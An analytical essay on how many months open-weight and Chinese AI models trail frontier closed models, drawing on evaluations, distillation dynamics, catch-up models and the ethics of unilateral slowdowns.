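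Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, while OpenAI's slightly earlier GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 score just below Kimi K2.6. Moonshot was therefore about five months behind. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 157.7, or 6.1 points higher.

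Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The score gap jumped to almost eight points, but the time lag was still about five months, because that lag depends on when Google passed Kimi K2.6's score.

Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the leaders are improving. The best score rose by 9.4 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, the leaders take about five and a half months to gain 6.1 points, which is close to the lag calculated from the release dates. If they were improving twice as fast, they would gain the same 6.1 points in less than three months.

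### Why the average is four months

Epoch AI's average lag for open models from January to May 2026 is only four months because it uses a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. All the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6's could plausibly be from 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Epoch AI deals with this by randomly redrawing its test results many times, so that some results appear more than once and others drop out, and recalculating the index each time. If the open model beats an earlier closed model in at least 5% of the redraws, Epoch AI counts the two as level. With 1,000 redraws, an open model that won 60 and lost 940 would count as level.

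For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The average time since that date was four months. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months. Six months is the more natural estimate, and four is closer to the smallest lag consistent with the scores.

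The six-month average is longer than Kimi K2.6's five months partly because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By 28 May, Kimi K2.6 on its own would have been more than six months behind.

### Results for different skills

The American and British governments have both tested Chinese open models. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Zhipu AI released it in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

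*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The other is a group of simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* also includes a cybersecurity index from October 2026 and a test of how well models interpret photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. scaling01 also estimated the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, on two general indexes.

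| Who measured it | Follower | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long simulated attacks | At least 7 months |
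| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, which slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek is. On the long attack, V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and wasn't the best at cybersecurity even when it was new. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

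Kimi K3's lag is about six weeks on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months on another index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and agent tasks, and scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability. A company choosing a cheap programming assistant might reasonably prefer the six-week figure, but someone asking whether China has caught up at the frontier shouldn't.

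None of these lags accounts for price, and the followers are ahead on price. AISI estimates that a simulated attack costing about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Public tests make followers look closer

Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to tests whose questions are public.

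An analysis of 17 tests, nine public and eight private, suggests that the size of the gap depends on whether the tests are public. It measured how long open models took to reach a given score, such as 40%, after a closed model first did. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

This comparison is imperfect because the private tests also tend to cover different skills, and some aren't completely private. For example, OpenAI had access to part of one mathematics test, which could have raised its scores and lengthened the apparent lag. The analysts also had to judge which pairs of models could be fairly compared, and they left most of those judgements to an AI model.

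CAISI's results point the same way, though. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 42% and 78%. (The public test is also easier, which leaves less room for a gap.)

Zhipu AI claimed that GLM-5.2 performed roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard programming tests, which would put it no more than two months behind. On CAISI's private test, it performed significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

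### Delayed releases and faulty hosting

Developers sometimes wait months to release a model after they finish training it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also estimate that Anthropic's Mythos model was ready by about mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable 5, the related model available to the public.

The lag between finished models is the lag between releases, plus the time the leader held its model back before release, minus the time the follower did. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches an American one five months after the American release. If the American company held its model back for four months and the Chinese company for one, the lag between finished models is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 months. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long release delays are nothing new, so they don't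 explain why followers might be catching up faster than before.

Models are also released at uneven intervals. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than one OpenAI model from 5 February and lower than another from 5 March. The American frontier must have passed Kimi K3's level between those dates, so scaling01 estimates a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. He also drew smooth trend lines through the best American and Chinese scores, which were about six months apart. The trend lines depend less on the timing of a single release, but they could hide a real leap by Kimi K3.

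The lags so far cover only leads that followers have already closed, so they leave out any lead that is still open, however large. Anthropic gave selected users access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161. If Chinese models stay on their trend, they will reach that score in March 2027, 11 months later, with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months. This forecast assumes that the estimate for Mythos is right.

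Faulty hosting, by contrast, makes open models look worse than they are. People who run private tests often don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they use a copy of the open model hosted by another company, which may run it with small, unnoticed errors. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Zhipu AI's published scores. Even so, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt from Zhipu AI that specifies the answer format.

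Hosting errors probably aren't the main reason for the longer lag on private tests, since CAISI hosted the model carefully and still found a wide gap. The usual estimates of four to six months are therefore more likely too short than too long.

### Open isn't the same as Chinese

The gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between Chinese and American ones. OpenAI and Google have released open models, and Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its best models private. People often treat the two comparisons as one because the best open models are now Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

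The distinction mattered more before mid-2024, when Meta's Llama models were among the best open ones, so an American company was following other American companies. Counting only Chinese open models in the analysis of 17 tests hardly changes the lag from July 2024 onwards, but makes it notably longer before then.

This helps explain two figures from Epoch AI that seem to conflict. Its average lag since 2023 is seven months for Chinese models but only three for open models, over nearly the same period. Meta's early models shorten the average lag for open models but don't affect the average for Chinese models. The lenient rule for counting open models as having caught up may explain some of the remaining difference.

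Some of the closest followers are American companies with closed models. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed that score on 5 February, so Meta was about two months behind.

### Do developers copy the leader where they are weakest?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. It used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models are rated separately in categories such as programming, mathematics and creative writing.

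They looked at 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model. For each of eight categories, they compared the old model's distance from its best rival with the new model's improvement. After they allowed for lasting differences between developers and for general progress in each category, the result was:

extra improvement = 0.48 × extra distance behind the best rival

If a developer was 10 points further behind in mathematics than in programming, its next model typically improved by 4.8 points more in mathematics. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

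Luck could produce a similar pattern. If a model's mathematics rating is too low by chance, its developer seems far behind, and the developer's next model seems to improve a lot because the bad luck doesn't repeat. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each half. The models hadn't changed, so any "improvement" between the two ratings had to be luck. Luck alone produced a figure of 0.10, far too small to explain 0.48.

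A further test by Raman and colleagues did not support reading this result as imitation. If developers were copying the leader's strengths, a stronger rival in a category should predict a stronger next model there, but the estimated effect was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12. That still leaves room for a small positive effect. The developer's own weakness mattered much more, perhaps because a weak skill is easier to improve than a strong one.

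The further test could also miss some kinds of imitation. Because it adjusts for progress that all developers make in the same quarter, it would barely detect an idea that improved every category at once, as reasoning may have done. Raman and colleagues say they can't identify the cause from their data. A developer could produce the whole pattern by fixing its own model's faults without looking at a rival's model.

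### Has the lag changed since 2023?

The lag between open and closed models has held roughly steady or grown slightly since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index, the longest series that uses one scale. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of seven points for January 2023 to October 2025, and four months and eight points for January to May 2026. The plausible range for the newer gap is seven to 11 points, so the gap may not have changed.

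A steady lag means followers have been improving about as fast as the leaders, though it can't show how fast they would have improved on their own. The lag has also varied around its long-run average. In the analysis of 17 tests, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since then.

Other measures suggest that followers are getting closer. On LM Arena, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, according to Raman and colleagues. But the tenth-ranked model can be a closed American one, and a smaller gap in votes doesn't necessarily mean that followers are fewer months behind.

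In cybersecurity, AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged the frontier by six to ten months, while newer ones lagged by four to seven. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and it cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them.

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They find that the lag halved with each era. It was eight and a half months for reasoning models and five or six for the recent models that work as agents. The halving implies a lag of about 17 months in the earliest era.

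That trend has only three data points, and it depends on which leading model the first lag is measured from. The 17 months run from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Meta's Llama 3.1. But Cloutier and colleagues also report that DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o, the last leading model of the same era, in seven and a half months. Starting from GPT-4o, the lags are seven and a half months, eight and a half, and then five or six, a much smaller improvement.

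## When is it true that one's own development changes nothing?

A developer's work doesn't change when a rival succeeds if the rival gains no time from an earlier success, or if someone else would have had the same success just as early. In every other case, the developer would delay the rival by holding back.

### A share of the remaining time

Suppose a rival working alone would succeed at date T. Somebody else succeeds first, at date t, and this removes a share s of the time the rival has left. The rival then succeeds at

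t + (1 − s)(T − t) = (1 − s)T + st

Suppose the rival would succeed in 2040 on its own (T), the first mover succeeds in 2030 (t), and that success cuts the rival's remaining time by half (s = 0.5). The rival then needs five more years instead of ten, so it succeeds in 2035. If the first mover succeeds a year later, in 2031, the rival succeeds half a year later. In general, each year of delay in the first success delays the rival by s years.

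The no-difference claim is therefore true only if s = 0 or the first mover can't change the date t. A rival can copy a lot and still have s = 0, as in the earlier example of a bomb project that receives a stolen design while it waits for plutonium.

Some of the estimates already described imply a value for s, which nobody can observe. York's "worst plausible" history of the hydrogen bomb implies an s of zero. In his "most probable" history, an American delay of about three years delays the Soviet bomb by one to three years, so s lies between about a third and one. The estimates that China's lag in AI would double without distillation imply an s of about a half.

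The formula also assumes that the rival was already trying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who thinks that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The company had been looking for something important to do, and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. This is weak evidence, since it is one unnamed person's guess. If that guess is right, ChatGPT prompted DeepSeek to start its language-model project rather than just speeding it up, and T might otherwise have been decades away.

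### Somebody else would have done it

The example so far assumes that only the first mover can succeed before 2040, but usually others can too. If the first mover holds back and another pioneer succeeds in 2032, the rival learns from that pioneer instead and finishes in 2036. Holding back then delays the rival by one year rather than five. The delay is s times the gap between the two pioneers. If they are a month apart and s is a half, the delay is about two weeks.

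This is a serious objection, and for a single company in a crowded field it may be decisive. But the gap should be measured to the date when the other pioneer would have succeeded on its own. Suppose one laboratory succeeds in 2030 and another in 2032. If the second halved its remaining time by learning from the first, it would have needed until 2034 alone. Without the first laboratory, the rival would then finish in 2037 instead of 2035. A close finish between two pioneers is therefore no better evidence that they succeeded independently than a short lag between a leader and a follower.

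The objection also gets weaker when several pioneers consider it together. Suppose three of them would succeed independently in 2030, 2031 and 2032:

| Who holds back | The rival succeeds in | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2035 | None |
| Only the 2031 pioneer | 2035 | None |
| Only the 2030 pioneer | Mid-2035 | 6 months |
| The 2030 and 2031 pioneers | 2036 | 1 year |
| All three | 2040 | 5 years |

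Each pioneer can say, correctly, that stopping alone would achieve little or nothing. Between them they bring the rival forward by five years.

Studies of independent discovery suggest that there is often another pioneer. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They concluded that when a culture has the necessary knowledge, somebody will take the next step. Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have only one author because the others stopped when they saw the result in print.

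The economist Jacob Schmookler thought lists of simultaneous inventions often treat different inventions as the same one. The psychologist Dean Simonton showed that chance alone could produce the pattern of repeated discoveries. If many people each have a small chance of making a discovery, and on average one of them succeeds, then about 37% of possible discoveries will be made by one person, 18% by two, 6% by three and 37% by no one. So the fact that many discoveries were made twice doesn't show that every discovery was bound to happen.

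The time between the discoveries matters even more for when the rival gets there. Charles Darwin had worked out natural selection by about 1838, and Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same idea in 1858, so this double discovery was spread over 20 years. The French and American physicists who found neutrons from fission in 1939 were only weeks apart, so if only the Paris group had kept silent, it could have gained very little time.

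Frontier AI looks more like the physics of 1939. Anthropic and OpenAI both passed the score of Meta's Muse Spark on the same day. If one of them had stopped the month before, Chinese developers would still have had a model of that quality to copy. It is harder to say how quickly the other would have reached that score without years of competition and shared ideas.

### A rival that follows month by month

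AI developers keep advancing after their first success, so a better description has both sides moving all the time. Suppose the leader advances 1.2 units of capability a month, and the follower advances 0.8 units through its own work plus a tenth of the gap between them, since a bigger gap leaves more to copy.

The gap settles at 4 units. At that distance the follower gains 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 units a month, the same as the leader, and reaches each level 3.3 months after the leader did (4 ÷ 1.2). An outsider would see two developers progressing at the same speed, although the follower would progress only two-thirds as fast alone.

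Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. scaling01 calls a similar quantity the forward-looking gap and warns that it is less certain than the lag, because it depends on assumptions about compute, talent and future growth. In this example, the follower starts at 1.2 units a month and slows down towards 0.8 as it runs out of things to copy. It draws level after

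(1 ÷ 0.1) × ln(1 + 0.1 × 4 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 4.1 months

That is about three weeks longer than the lag. After that it is on its own, at 0.8 units a month.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. Starting from a gap of 4 units, the follower would respond like this:

| Leader's new pace | What happens to the gap | Follower's eventual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (no change) | Stays at 4 units | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | Shrinks towards 2 units | 1.0 |
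| 0.8 | Shrinks towards zero | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | The follower overtakes after 11 months | 0.8 |
| 0 | The follower draws level after 4.1 months and overtakes | 0.8 |

As long as the leader stays faster than the follower could go alone, every reduction in its pace eventually slows the follower by the same amount. Below 0.8, slowing down further only gives away the lead. (A leader that has fallen behind could start copying its rival, which the table ignores.)

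A temporary pause by the leader delays the follower mostly after the pause has ended. Suppose the leader stops for three months and then resumes at its old pace. When the pause ends, the gap has shrunk from 4 units to 0.9, and the follower is only about 12 days behind its old schedule. But the follower now has very little to copy, so it slows down. A year after the leader resumes, the follower is more than two months behind its old schedule, and in the long run it falls the full three months behind.

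### How much of the follower's pace is its own?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same kind of equation to study agreements to pause frontier AI. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, and a "diffusion" term also closes 10.6% of the gap each month. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped.

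Gan's follower takes twice its lag to catch up, compared with 1.2 times in the simple example, because it depends more on the leader. It gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, while the follower in the simple example gets a third, so Gan's follower slows down more sharply when there is nothing new to copy.

Gan calculated the 81% from two estimates, and nobody has measured it. He took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. He then worked out how much diffusion would make those two numbers consistent. In a simplified version of the calculation with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies that the follower gets 94% of its progress from the leader if the lag is four months, and 58% if it is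 eight. Because Gan's figure is based on the AI Futures Project's estimates, the agreement between them doesn't confirm either.

We can roughly check the number against China's share of compute. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute. In his main scenario, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, so its pace is 13% of the leader's. But China has about a sixteenth of America's AI compute, or 6%, which should give it a quarter of the leader's pace. Gan finds that a follower at 27% of the leader's pace catches up in 9.1 months. So if compute is the right guide, the United States would have about nine months after a halt before China caught up, rather than a year.

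Catch-up time can also shrink while the gap stays the same. In Gan's scenario, both countries agree to stop development, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower secretly resumed at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, but if it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more compute. Inspectors who looked only at the two countries' best models would see no change.

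### Would China slow down if America did?

In the second half of 2026, several writers reversed the usual argument that the United States can't slow down because of China. People who make that argument sometimes also say that Chinese developers depend on copying American models. mtslive's *America First* points out that the two claims seem to be in tension. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might be enough to slow everyone's, without a treaty. mtslive calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from the public abilities of American ones.

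ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies gain from more than copying the leader's answers, so it calls the process "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind others to avoid the wind, rather than "distillation". A company a few months behind can buy the same training data and practice tasks for far less than the first buyer paid, and it knows which of the leader's efficiency tricks have worked.

ChinaTalk considers two government limits that would slow development, one on the compute that American companies put into research and one on their use of AI to do it. Either would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. Under the earlier rule of 3.25 months per doubling, halving America's compute would shorten the lead predicted by compute alone from 13 months to just under ten.

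Alternatively, American companies could keep building at full speed but hold each finished model back for longer. If drafting is worth six months to Chinese companies and American companies wait an extra six months before each release, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh material, and the balance between the two might hardly change. This would delay public access without slowing the frontier, so it wouldn't satisfy anyone worried about what companies do with their models internally.

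The AI Futures Project agrees that American restraint would slow China, which would have weaker models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal. It also argues that American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign government, so if they rushed to build far more powerful AI, China might steal it almost at once. Going slowly while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Even so, the project thinks slowing down alone would gain "at most a year or so".

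These arguments are right about a moderate slowdown, but they don't show that China would stop if America stopped. The water-skier comparison is misleading here, because a skier sinks when the boat stops, while a Chinese laboratory would carry on at its own pace. The Hindustan Times suggests more cautiously that a water-skier might not overtake even a slowing towboat. That depends on how much America slows and how fast China could move alone. China's speed alone could be an eighth, a quarter or two-thirds of the American pace, and nobody has good evidence on which.

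### Three ways the argument could fail

Followers might change their methods. ByteDance's decision to give up distillation shows that a large company can at least choose to. As early as July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower", according to AI Under Heaven.

In the simple model, if American countermeasures halve the copying, from a tenth of the gap each month to a twentieth, the gap doubles to 8 units and the catch-up time rises from 4.1 months to 8.1. But if the follower responds by raising its own pace from 0.8 to 1.0, the gap returns to 4 units and the catch-up time falls to 3.6 months. The leader would then have the same lead as before the countermeasures, but less time to spare and much less influence over its rival's speed.

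For now, the incentives in China mostly favour copying. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distilled Claude "just to be fast", because they were short of chips and good data and faced fierce competition. In August 2026 the Communist Party's theory magazine, *Qiushi*, defended distillation as a legitimate practice. But an American slowdown would change these incentives, because copying saves time only while there is something new to copy. A long pause would give Chinese companies a good reason to invest in their own research. AI Under Heaven also mentions the possibility that China could copy a system able to improve itself, after which it would never need to copy from the United States again.

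A pause doesn't remove models that are already on sale, so a follower can keep copying them. In the simple example, the follower gets 0.8 of the 4 units it needs by copying after the leader has stopped. Companies have started to hide their models' reasoning, but ChinaTalk explains that Claude often edits code and runs tests on the programmer's own computer. A distiller can therefore still collect those edits and tests, check the code automatically and train on whatever works.

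The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes might even make copying easier. Under one version, companies would have to devote all their compute to serving outside customers, leaving none for building better models. Some of those customers could be distillers, and the companies would have a strong incentive to find more buyers.

Finally, each American company makes its own decision. If one stops and its competitors continue, Chinese developers can copy the competitors, and the company that stopped has achieved about as much as the 2031 pioneer in the table. The AI Futures Project warns that voluntary limits are fragile because any leading company could abandon them and restart the race. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms specialist Ma Jihua doubts that the limits would ever begin. American companies, he says, "all want others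 to slow down while they keep running". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper that tends to present American safety concerns as a cover for protectionism, but Ma's prediction is reasonable for companies left to themselves. A law that bound all of them would avoid this problem, so the argument that China follows in America's wake supports such a law much more than it supports one company stopping alone.

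### Effect and responsibility

If a company's restraint really would change nothing, does that excuse it for going ahead? The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this question in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples was a scientist who takes a job developing weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it.

Glover distinguished the excuse that my contribution is too small to matter from the excuse that someone else would do the same thing in my place. He answered the first excuse by imagining 100 armed bandits who come to a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The following week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches are gone. Glover thought we should count each bandit as doing a hundredth of the harm to each villager,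 even though nobody could perceive that hundredth.

The same reasoning applies to information. If 100 engineers each let slip a detail that saves a rival one day, none of them has made a detectable difference, but if the savings add up, the rival finishes more than three months early.

The excuse that someone else would do it is hard to answer by pointing to the harm one person does, because a replacement would do the same harm. Glover gave a lot of weight to consequences, and he thought people who use this excuse often overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others. If there are no such effects, someone who cares only about consequences has little reason to object.

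Derek Parfit gave a different answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act makes no difference by itself. The actions of the three pioneers in the table form such a set if the rival's earlier success is harmful. None of the pioneers can excuse its own development by pointing to the other two, since all three could do the same and the rival would still arrive five years early.

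Parfit's answer is convincing about blame but less helpful to a company deciding what to do. If its rivals are certain to continue, a company that stops gives up whatever good it could have done as a leader and does not delay them. Responsible companies may then have more reason to press for a rule that applies to all companies than to stop development.

An actor can speed up a rival without being to blame. Linwei Ding's theft of Google's files may have helped a Chinese company, but Google was the victim. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT led rivals to release chatbots sooner, and many people find those chatbots useful. Whether speeding up a rival is wrong depends on what the rival builds and on what the first mover could have foreseen.

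### A rival that comes later still comes

Suppose a first mover accepts that its success would bring the rival forward. It could still decide to go ahead, because holding back has a price. In the formula at the beginning, each year of delay holds the rival back by s years and costs the first mover 1 − s years of its lead. With T = 2040 and s = 0.5, both are six months:

| First success | Rival succeeds | Leader's time alone |
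|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| 2034 | 2037 | 3 years |
| 2038 | 2039 | 1 year |
| Never | 2040 | None, and the rival is first |

People who agree about s can still disagree about what to do. Someone who mainly fears the technology will prefer the bottom of this table, where the world goes without it for ten more years, while someone who mainly fears the rival will prefer the top. Sacks assumes the lead is what matters, so showing him that American progress speeds up China's wouldn't necessarily change his mind.

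As s approaches one, the disagreement fades, because the rival waits almost as long as the leader and restraint barely shortens the lead. As s approaches zero, each year of restraint shortens the lead by a full year and delays no one else.

Gan's scenario shows how much the benefit of a leader's pause can depend on whether the follower is still dangerous after the leader finishes. He assumes a very dangerous technology, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29%. But these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them reaches the goal, for example because the winner can protect the world from the other's mistakes. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with a race and 94% with the pause. The scenario is illustrative,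 so the comparison is useful but the probabilities themselves are no guide to the real risk.

The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. In the same scenario, a rule that limits the monthly risk from the leader's own work raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when both countries' models are already powerful, which gives the follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

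A delay has to be long enough for people to do what they want with it. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could get about a year on its own, which could substantially reduce the risk if the country used it well. An agreement with China could extend the delay to years or even decades, because China would slow down by choice as well as because it had nothing to copy.
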